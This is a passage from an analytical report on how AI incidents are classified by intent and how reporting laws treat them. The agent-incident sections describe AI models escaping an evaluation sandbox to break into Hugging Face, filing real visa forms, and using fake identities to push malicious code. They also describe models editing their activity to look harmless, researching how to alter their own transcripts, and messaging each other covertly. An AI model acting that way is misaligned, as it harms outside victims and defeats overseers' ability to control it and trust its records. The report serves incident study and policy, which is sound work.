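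Sometimes users state their purpose. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a romance scam probably run from Cambodia. Some of its workers asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Others had ChatGPT write daily reports that assigned each target a "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to extract in the final payment.

Statements like these are strong evidence of purpose, since a person asking for tax advice has little reason to invent them, but they are weaker evidence of harm. The messages suggested that the group was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either claim. Workers in a scam center may exaggerate their results to a supervisor.

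OpenAI relied heavily on public records to judge the intent of a second Cambodian operation, which posed as law firms that recover money for fraud victims. Its investigators found no sign that the firms had licenses, and some of the street addresses did not appear to exist. The FBI and at least one real law firm had also warned the public about the scam. Outsiders can repeat these checks, which makes the finding easier to trust than one that depends on private chats.

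### When the words are harmless

Identifying covert influence operations, in which people try to sway public opinion while hiding who they are, depends most on evidence from outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) defines them as deceptive attempts that do not reveal "the true identity or intentions of the actors". The definition includes purpose and concealment, and the text a model writes may be quite ordinary.

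In that case, users in Russia mostly asked ChatGPT for social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, which described itself as an expert community in Israel. Any research institute might want such posts, but these users also told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian, and the institute's website was largely a façade. Investigators checked 36 articles attributed to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name.

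A few real people in Israel also seemed to represent the institute, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected with the users in Russia. They may have been partners in the deception, or they may have believed the institute was genuine. A single intent label for the whole operation would hide that uncertainty.

OpenAI's June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes users who asked for comic strips about data centers and rising electricity prices. They based one request on an article in a real regional newspaper. An American annoyed by a power bill could have asked for the same comic strip. These users stood out because they wrote their prompts in Chinese, posed as Americans online, and uploaded a work report that set out how to influence opinion and avoid detection by social media platforms.

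A second group in that report called its accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI judged that the group was probably supporting the interests of the Chinese Communist Party but could not establish which institution its members worked for.

The evidence of deception in both cases is fairly strong. But OpenAI was judging political speech about the data centers its business depends on, and the second group was connected with accounts that attacked OpenAI itself. The company published screenshots of posts but not the full conversations, so readers have to take much of the finding on trust. To its credit, it also reported that the campaigns exploited concerns people already had and attracted little attention.

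### When the model carries out the attack

The October 2025 cases mostly involved people who obtained text or code from a chatbot and used it elsewhere. In most of the cyber operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, AI systems carried out or coordinated parts of the attack, so the company's logs can contain evidence of the intrusion as well as the preparations for it.

The activity of one group, which Anthropic connects with Russian espionage, was enough to show its intent without outside evidence such as a Telegram post. The group used Claude to run commands on victims' systems, collect passwords and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Whenever a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. The group also scanned the email and remote access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organizations.

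This makes observed behavior a better guide to purpose than it was when the model only wrote code. Some cases are still unclear, because companies hire security testers to break into their systems, and a tester may issue many of the same commands as a criminal. The difference is whether the system's owner gave permission, which might be recorded in a contract the AI company has never seen.

Investigators may also misjudge who was responsible when they rely on the logs. Anthropic found that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because one person can now run a campaign that used to require a skilled team. One attacker spent about three weeks using a stolen API key, a code that gives software access to a model and identifies the paying customer. Investigators who attached an intent label to that account would have blamed the registered customer, who was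 a victim.

Another attacker claimed to have received bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, the same user did legitimate security research on these companies and also extorted them, so a record of the case would need a separate intent label for each activity.

### The 832 banned accounts

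Case studies cannot show how common a behavior is among attackers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic took a step toward measuring this by coding a larger set of cases in a uniform way. They examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

In the study, researchers selected accounts by judged intent and then classified them by observed technique. They started with accounts that automated safeguards and human investigators had identified as breaking the company's rules on cyber activity, and kept those with enough detail to analyze. They then summarized what each account had done and matched the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attackers' behavior. The catalog divides attacks into tactics, such as getting into a system or stealing data from it, and lists specific techniques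 for each.

The 13,873 recorded observations cover 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The typical account used Claude for 16 techniques. Most of the activity was preparation.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defenses (all techniques) | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a local system | 55.9% |
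| Moving from one machine to others in a network | 6.5% |

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through a network scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The number of techniques was a poor guide to risk. An espionage group that the company had exposed in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group stood out because it had built a system in which Claude carried out many stages of the attack with little human help.

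The score is the sum of its parts rather than their product, so that a case with unclear intent doesn't score zero. Suppose each part ran from 0 to 1 and counted equally. An inexperienced user who accidentally produces a self-spreading attack program might get 0 for threat profile, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0.6 for potential impact. The product is 0, but the sum is 1.5 out of 3, which would be a score of 50. Adding the parts is a good way to keep doubtful cases visible, although a sample of accounts banned for malicious activity probably includes few accidental users.

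The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the study period to 56.1 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but they also saw more users asking for help inside networks they had already entered. Both explanations are plausible, and the sample cannot separate them. The study's claim that the number of such attackers is growing needs other evidence, because bans also increase when a company looks harder for misuse.

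The larger limitation is that the study leaves out accounts that weren't banned, which include uncaught attackers and honest users who made similar requests. The study can therefore estimate what share of banned users asked for a technique, but not what share of the people who ask for it are malicious, which is what a company needs to know when deciding whether to block a request.

About 538 of the banned accounts asked Claude for help disguising files. If 600 Claude accounts had asked for such help in total, about 90 percent of them would have been among these banned accounts, and a strict rule might make sense. If 5,000 had asked, the figure would be about 11 percent. The larger total is plausible because software companies disguise code to protect it from copying, but we can't tell from a sample of banned accounts which total is closer to the truth.

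Missing accounts can also distort comparisons within the sample. Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.28) between a user's technical skill and the rest of the risk score. But if highly skilled attackers are better at avoiding detection, the most dangerous of them may be missing from the sample, and the true correlation could be stronger.

The technique labels also depend on intent. ATT&CK catalogs what attackers do, and applying the label "malware development" requires judging what a program is for. The researchers labeled summaries of accounts that the company had already judged malicious, so they had reason to choose that label for code that might otherwise have been considered a testing tool. A fairer test would give labelers a mix of banned and ordinary accounts without telling them which were which.

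Anthropic has since started asking about purpose earlier. It blocks some requests, such as those for ransomware, and sends riskier dual-use work through a verification program that lets defenders continue. A verified identity is useful evidence that a chat log cannot provide. But safeguards have also mistakenly blocked defenders, including Hugging Face's investigators.

### When a company calls the police

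A company can ban a user simply for breaking its rules, but before referring a user to the police, reviewers have to predict what the user will do next. Al-Sibai, in Futurism, quoted an early version of OpenAI's rule, under which the company might contact the police over "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". By February 2026, OpenAI required an imminent and credible risk of such harm, according to 1News (2026).

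A mass shooting that month showed how much depends on the word "imminent". An 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then died of a self-inflicted gunshot wound. Newsday reported that the attacker first killed two family members at home and then went to a nearby school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account over its chats in June 2025, more than seven months earlier. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) describes those chats as about gun violence.

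O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, set out the main facts, which are undisputed, in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. Software had detected the account, and human reviewers had considered banning it and referring it to the police. They made no referral because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". After the attack, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second account.

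CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) also reports OpenAI's confirmation that staff considered a referral. The details of that debate are less certain. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to call the police.

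The reviewers may have applied their rule correctly and still missed someone who later killed. An attack seven months away is not imminent in the usual sense, even if the danger is credible. The attacker may also have had no plan in June. Shortly after the shooting, the police said the motive was unclear, although they had the attacker's devices and online history to examine, far more evidence than the reviewers had from one banned account.

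O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the same account today. Reviewers can now see a risk of imminent violence even if the user doesn't mention a target, method or time. Turki (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, reported in April that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was "deeply sorry" that it had not alerted the police.

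The apology is understandable, but one terrible case cannot show where the threshold for reporting should be. To set it well, the company would need to know how many other accounts looked equally worrying in June 2025 but were not followed by violence. Mass killers are far rarer than the one malicious account in a thousand in the example above, so a lower threshold will send the police to many people who would never have hurt anyone. Edelson's article quotes OpenAI's concern that an unannounced police visit could cause a young person "distress". That harm is real, though small next to eight deaths, and the right balance depends on numbers that nobody outside the company has.

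Outsiders have had trouble getting even the chats in this case. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, and the province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026). OpenAI's policy on government requests is to disclose user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). The AI Incident Database's entry is about the company's alleged failure to alert the police, which an editor can document without knowing what the attacker intended in June.

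OpenAI has since published one figure, more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The company gave no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026), and there is no baseline for comparison (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). The number could reflect more dangerous users, a looser threshold or more reviewers. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026). The report would be most useful if it included how many accounts OpenAI reviewed and what the police found.

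Anthropic's practice is harder to assess. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counted two police referrals by the company within six weeks and found no published threshold for either. One concerned a user who had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive.

OpenAI has decided not to judge intent for some subjects. In October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers obtained them. Bot Mutiny reported that the limits apply regardless of the user's age or reason for asking. Reviewers no longer have to guess who is dangerous before the limits apply, but a historian will get the same restricted answer as someone planning an attack.

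## Incidents in which no person intended an attack

When AI companies investigate an attack, they try to find out who was behind the account and what that person wanted. But in several incidents in 2026, no one intended an attack. These incidents involved AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running commands and using software, and happened while the people in charge were testing the agents' abilities.

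### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On July 16, 2026, it disclosed that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) uses the words "attacker" and "adversary". The company had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement agencies.

The company did not know which model the agents ran on. It considered two possibilities, both wrong: a commercial model that someone had "jailbroken", or tricked into ignoring its safeguards, and an unrestricted "open-weight" model, which anyone can download and run. In either case, someone would have been misusing a model.

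On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation. The company was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well the models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to test the limits of their ability. OpenAI intended the exercises to stay in an isolated environment, but the models got out and went looking for solutions in Hugging Face's systems.

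| Field | July 16 | July 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Unknown attacker using AI agents | OpenAI's models, run by OpenAI |
| Human intent | Presumably malicious | To test the models, not to attack Hugging Face |
| Cause | Deliberate attack with a jailbroken or unrestricted model | Models left the test environment during an evaluation |
| Conduct | Ran code, collected credentials, moved between internal systems | No change |
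| Hugging Face systems entered | Several internal clusters of servers | No change |
| Harm | Unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials | No change |

Investigators later found that the models had also used four accounts at other online services, and that some agents had copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. These findings added to the description of conduct and harm without contradicting it, but the actor, intent and cause fields needed new entries.

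An editor using the MIT causal taxonomy on July 16 would probably have labeled the incident "human" and "intentional" and put it under malicious actors and misuse. Five days later, the editor would have labeled the main cause "AI" and put the incident under AI system safety. The intent label would have depended on whether the editor considered OpenAI's goal or the models'. A label for the outcome, such as "unauthorized access to data", would have been correct on both dates.

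Hugging Face's investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events, a fuller record of conduct than most victims have, but they still did not learn from it that there was no human attacker. OpenAI provided that correction. Its monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and its staff connected the activity with Hugging Face the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). If OpenAI had not made that connection, or had not disclosed it, databases might still list the intrusion as a criminal attack.

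AI safeguards also misclassified the investigators as attackers. The investigators wanted to analyze the logs with AI models, which meant submitting many real attack commands. They first tried commercial models, which blocked the requests because, according to Hugging Face, the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model they could run on their own servers.

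This is an extreme case of the dual-use problem, because the defenders were submitting the attacker's own commands. A company that counted blocked requests as attempted attacks would have included the defenders' requests. Hugging Face advised defenders to have their own model ready before an incident, but did not argue against safeguards. The software developer Simon Willison drew the stronger conclusion that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its program for trusted defenders, which may help that well-known company but not smaller, unvetted ones.

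### Visa forms and malicious code

In a second case, an Anthropic model was instructed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of them and reported no compromise of its systems.

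An official who saw only the applications might have taken them for spam or a clumsy fraud. Anthropic knew what the model's instructions were and could explain them. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) connects the company's disclosures with a White House demand that developers report such incidents.

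In October, US agencies published guidance with a category for such events, the "control incident". As Hoefer explains the term, a control incident occurs when an agent does something serious that nobody told it to do and undermines the limits its operator set. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The definition excludes cases caused mainly by an adversary's directions, such as instructions hidden in a document the agent reads.

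The control incident category is defined mostly by model behavior, but its exclusion depends on human intent. On July 16, Hugging Face could not have known whether it was dealing with the results of a control incident, because it did not know whether anyone had directed the agents.

The third case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. They occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

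In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, this would probably be a near miss because a person outside the system stopped it.

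If a human had done all this, few investigators would doubt the intent. OpenAI uses evidence such as choosing targets, inventing identities and covering tracks to tell attackers from ordinary users. But AISI had asked only for a solution to the exercise, and nobody had told the model to deceive anyone.

The test conditions explain part of the behavior. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards, and it had not told the agents to leave real people alone. Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the exercise look unsolvable within its rules. But some agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly, so the faulty instructions cannot fully explain the behavior.

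### Does a model's goal count as intent?

Although no person intended these attacks, the agents' actions served some goal. The best reason to record that goal is that it helps predict what a model will do next.

Most agents already had the correct answer to their exercise, and many kept working on the intrusion for days afterward. On July 21, OpenAI described its models as trying to obtain test solutions, but that goal alone does not explain why they continued.

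METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a different motive. The agents seemed to attack mainly to understand the program that would score the exercises. They believed it would check how they had found their answers, but OpenAI's version did not. OpenAI's August account still treats looking up solutions as a primary motive, but agrees that concern about scoring led many agents to continue.

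The difference helps predict an agent's behavior. An agent will stop once it has an answer if that is its goal, but if its goal is to pass an inspection, it may also try to falsify the evidence of how it worked. METR found that agents had done extensive research on altering their own transcripts. A developer who had recorded only "stole test solutions" might not have looked for such research.

An agent's goal can also suggest which tasks may lead to an incident. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and 93 percent of the exercises they discussed during the intrusion were among those 198. Agents that keep trying to pass a test they may have no legitimate way to pass are an obvious risk, and a developer can respond by removing impossible exercises or rewarding agents for stopping.

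Some researchers already have categories for incidents in which no person intended an attack. Anthropic uses "agentic misalignment" for cases in which a model pursues "its own motivation" against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model.

The argument against recording a model's goal as intent is that the goal is inferred, and less securely than a person's would be. Anthropic's reversal supports this argument. On July 30, the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to real systems during hacking exercises. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic said the models seemed to have believed their targets were part of a simulation, so the incidents were closer to operational failures. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated the belief as a fact about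 Mythos 5.

In September, Anthropic withdrew the explanation, though the actions in the logs were the same as in July. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now blamed misalignment, a failure of the model to act as its developers intend. It said the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

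For the new assessment, Anthropic's researchers mainly read the models' actions and written reasoning more thoroughly, but they also ran experiments. They restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

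Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the UK test for AISI. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat harmful behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when a model reasoned that it was in a simulation.

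These experiments show that a model is in some ways easier to investigate than a person. A developer can rerun a model with one fact changed, and so learn things about it that the police could never learn about a suspect. But the experiments measure what a model tends to do under given conditions, and a record can include that without claiming anything about what the model wanted.

Measured tendencies may also be enough for prediction. In Anthropic's replication of a flawed exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports more attack activity from that model than from OpenAI's earlier ones. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when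 they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. These results all come from artificial settings, and Anthropic is cautious about applying its own to the real world.

A single incident may also involve many agents that behave differently. By METR's count, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI published reasoning from one agent that called the activity "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. Another noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but still had the goal in mind. An editor who had to record a single intent for "the model" would have to ignore some of these agents.

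Most editors could not determine a model's intent. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, worked from about 1,300 transcripts and used roughly $400,000 worth of access to AI models, but still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. People who label incidents from press reports will have much less to work with. Forlini wrote that OpenAI had disclosed that the models were not acting with malicious intent, but OpenAI's post describes only their pursuit of a test result and does not mention malice. The same article quotes a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", because it made destructive requests only in a mode that simulates the result. That is useful evidence, but a careful attacker would also avoid causing damage.

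A reader who finds "reckless" in an incident record could easily assume its legal sense, which implies that someone recognized the risk. Anthropic uses the word for a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, which researchers can test without establishing whether the model recognized the risk.

### What happens to the label "misuse"

If a model's goal counts as intent, the Hugging Face intrusion is an intentional incident without a human attacker, a combination the MIT taxonomy allows. Calling it misuse goes further, because misuse is something a person does with a system. If a database classified the intrusion as misuse, it would be counted together with the Arup fraud, and a rise in the misuse figures could mean more criminals or more badly contained tests. Banning accounts might stop some of the criminals, but it would not improve the containment of tests.

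If only human intent counts, the intrusion is not misuse in the narrow sense and belongs with failures and accidents, such as Facebook's mistranslation of "good morning". OpenAI's staff deliberately ran models with reduced safeguards, but they did not set out to harm Hugging Face. Hacking law may raise a similar question, since the security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, for *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that it depends on whether someone "knowingly" hacks a website. Classifying the incident by intent describes the people accurately but doesn't help a security team, which needs to know that the agents stole credentials and moved through a network much as a criminal would.

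Perset and Aranda's phrase "unintentional misuse" could cover these incidents if running such models without enough containment counts as using them wrongly, but "misuse" would then cover almost any careless operation of an AI system.

AISI distinguishes people who deliberately misuse public models from agents that take "unintended action beyond their authorised scope". This is the better choice because it keeps "misuse" as a judgment about a person and lets a separate field record what the agent did and whether anyone instructed it to. A note can record the agent's apparent goal, along with the outputs or experiments that support it. If the intrusion at Hugging Face had been recorded this way on July 16, human intent should have been entered as "undetermined", and OpenAI's announcement would have supplied the missing information without exposing an error in the record.

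## What reporting laws count

AI companies disclosed many of the 2026 incidents voluntarily and when they chose. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, it waited a month before writing to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

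Reporting laws remove part of this choice by requiring reports of some incidents. In July 2025, only China and the EU required them for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California now requires them too, and New York and Illinois will start in early 2027.

Each duty has a trigger (the kind of event that must be reported), a reporter, a deadline and a recipient. The trigger matters most for classification, because an event that does not meet it may never enter an official record.

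| Duty | Trigger | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Serious incident": one of four kinds of harm | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The same | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
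| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident": one of three kinds of harm, or deception of the developer by a model | Developers of frontier models, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same as California's | Developers of frontier models, to a new state agency | 72 hours | Starts in early 2027 |
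| US federal guidance, October 2026 | Control incidents and near misses | Developers, to three federal agencies | None that binds | Voluntary |

Under all four statutory duties, an attacker's purpose is irrelevant to whether a company must report.

### One EU definition, two duties

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four harms. Sidhu and colleagues quote the list in Article 3(49):

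- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The AI Act's reporting trigger is based on outcomes, like the OECD's definition, but is harder to meet. A cyberattack that cuts off a city's power for one night meets the OECD's definition because it disrupts critical infrastructure. Under the AI Act, the attack would need to cause some other serious harm, because the disruption is not irreversible.

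If a chatbot's advice leads to a fatal poisoning, the death can count whether the person who asked was a murderer or a patient who trusted the wrong dose. But the European Commission's draft guidance may lead companies to report the patient's case more often. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, the guidance's examples of an incident or malfunction include misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behavior. The voice-cloning tool in the invoice fraud had none of these problems. A company that follows the examples closely could overlook harm from a system that worked as designed, although the word "indirectly" is broad enough to cover it.

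Article 55 applies this definition to the general-purpose models that the Act describes as having "systemic risk". Their developers have had to report serious incidents since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce this duty a year later, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. The Commission has published a reporting form and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

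"Without undue delay" doesn't specify a number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it. They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. Signatories promise a first report within two days of learning of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen for the other serious harms. Cybersecurity breaches are not among the Act's four harms. A breach is something a person or an agent does to a computer system, and it can happen without any of those harms.

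Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. Their providers must notify a national authority within two days of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days of a death and fifteen days of any other serious incident. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. A company that fails to report could pay up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

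This duty was due to start in August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the EU's rules for high-risk systems. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The amended text of *Article 113*, which sets the start dates, postpones the Article 73 reporting duty indirectly. It delays three sections of Chapter III, while the European Commission's *Article 73* page places the duty in Chapter IX. Chapter III contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and until those rules apply, Article 73 has nothing to apply to. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, accordingly gives the later dates for the reporting duty itself.

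Even after 2027, Article 73 reports will not be a complete count of serious incidents. Some providers of stand-alone high-risk systems already have an equivalent reporting duty under other EU laws. Under paragraph 9, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*, these providers need to report only breaches of fundamental rights to the AI authority. A researcher who counted only those reports would miss any injuries the providers' systems cause.

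### The state laws

California's SB 53 requires developers of "frontier" models, the largest and most capable ones, to report any "critical safety incident". The term has four categories:

- **Stolen or altered weights:** someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophic harm:** a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
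- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer in order to evade control, under conditions discussed below.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

These categories don't mention an attacker's purpose, but they require much more harm from misuse than from accidents. A developer must report a model that escapes its control and injures one person. But if someone deliberately uses a model to kill ten people, no category clearly applies, because the developer kept control, nobody stole the weights and the death toll is below the catastrophic level. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, with eight victims, would apparently have fallen outside SB 53 even if the attacker's chats had contributed to it. A similar attack in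 Europe could be a serious incident under the AI Act if the model's answers had at least indirectly led to a death.

The statute's definition of catastrophic risk also relies on criminal law. It covers, among other things, a model that acts without meaningful human oversight and does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. These crimes normally require a guilty state of mind. To apply the definition literally, an official would have to imagine a human in the model's place and decide what that human would have intended.

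The developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The public can also report these incidents through a confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries are not incident reports, but they give the state information about models that the public cannot use yet.

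New York's RAISE Act originally had its own trigger, based on the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers replaced it with California's definition before the Act took effect. Illinois' SB 315 uses essentially the same definition. The New York and Illinois laws both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Developers will have only one definition to learn, but an event it doesn't cover won't have to be reported under any of the three states' laws.

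In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object to how New York decides who must report. The RAISE Act identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that this misses the risks of agents, which depend more on their autonomy, where people use them and which tools they can operate. A developer also cannot observe what happens to an open-weight model after someone downloads it. Matias and Zhang would spread reporting across the companies that adapt and run models. This would also help with misuse, since an attacker who wants to avoid a developer's monitoring has good reason to choose an open-weight model.

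### When a model deceives its developer

SB 53's deception category is the only one that a model can meet without harming anyone. It applies when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer "to subvert" the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The category describes conduct, but "deceptive" and "to subvert" also imply a purpose. One agent might delete its activity log because the disk is full, and another might do it so that nobody will see what it did. Both would leave the same gap in the record, as the fraudster and the prankster left identical logs on the voice company's servers, but only the second agent sounds deceptive. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to rely on the agents' written reasoning or rerun them under changed conditions.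 Even a developer can easily get this wrong, as Anthropic's withdrawn explanation of its own models' behavior shows.

A regulator could avoid most of the problem by asking whether the model gave its developer false information about its activity or hid true information, and whether this made the developer's controls or monitoring less effective. Both can be checked in logs. The agent with the full disk might then trigger a needless report, but that would do little harm, and a developer would probably want to know if its agents were deleting logs, whatever the reason.

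The exclusion for evaluations also depends on purpose, in this case the purpose of the people who designed the test. The exclusion is sensible because developers deliberately create situations in which a model might deceive them, and if they had to report every time it did, they would have a reason to test less. But the same transcript could be reportable or exempt depending on what the researchers were trying to provoke. Researchers can at least write down the aim of a test before they run it, which makes their intent much easier to establish than an attacker's or a model's.

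### Was the Hugging Face intrusion reportable?

California officials decided that the intrusion was not reportable under SB 53. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, that it "did not meet the threshold" (Mission Local, 2026). A spokesperson added that lawmakers had not intended the law to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

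In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) reached a similar but more tentative conclusion in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* by going through the definition. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category was left.

Arnold and Llerena considered it possible that the agents had deceived OpenAI, since the agents bypassed its restrictions and used stolen information to complete its test. But the agents might simply have used every available means of solving the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide anything. The exclusion for evaluations arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the exercises to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was the last, that the incident demonstrate a materially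 increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought an intrusion with limited costs and no injuries was too remote from mass casualties to meet it.

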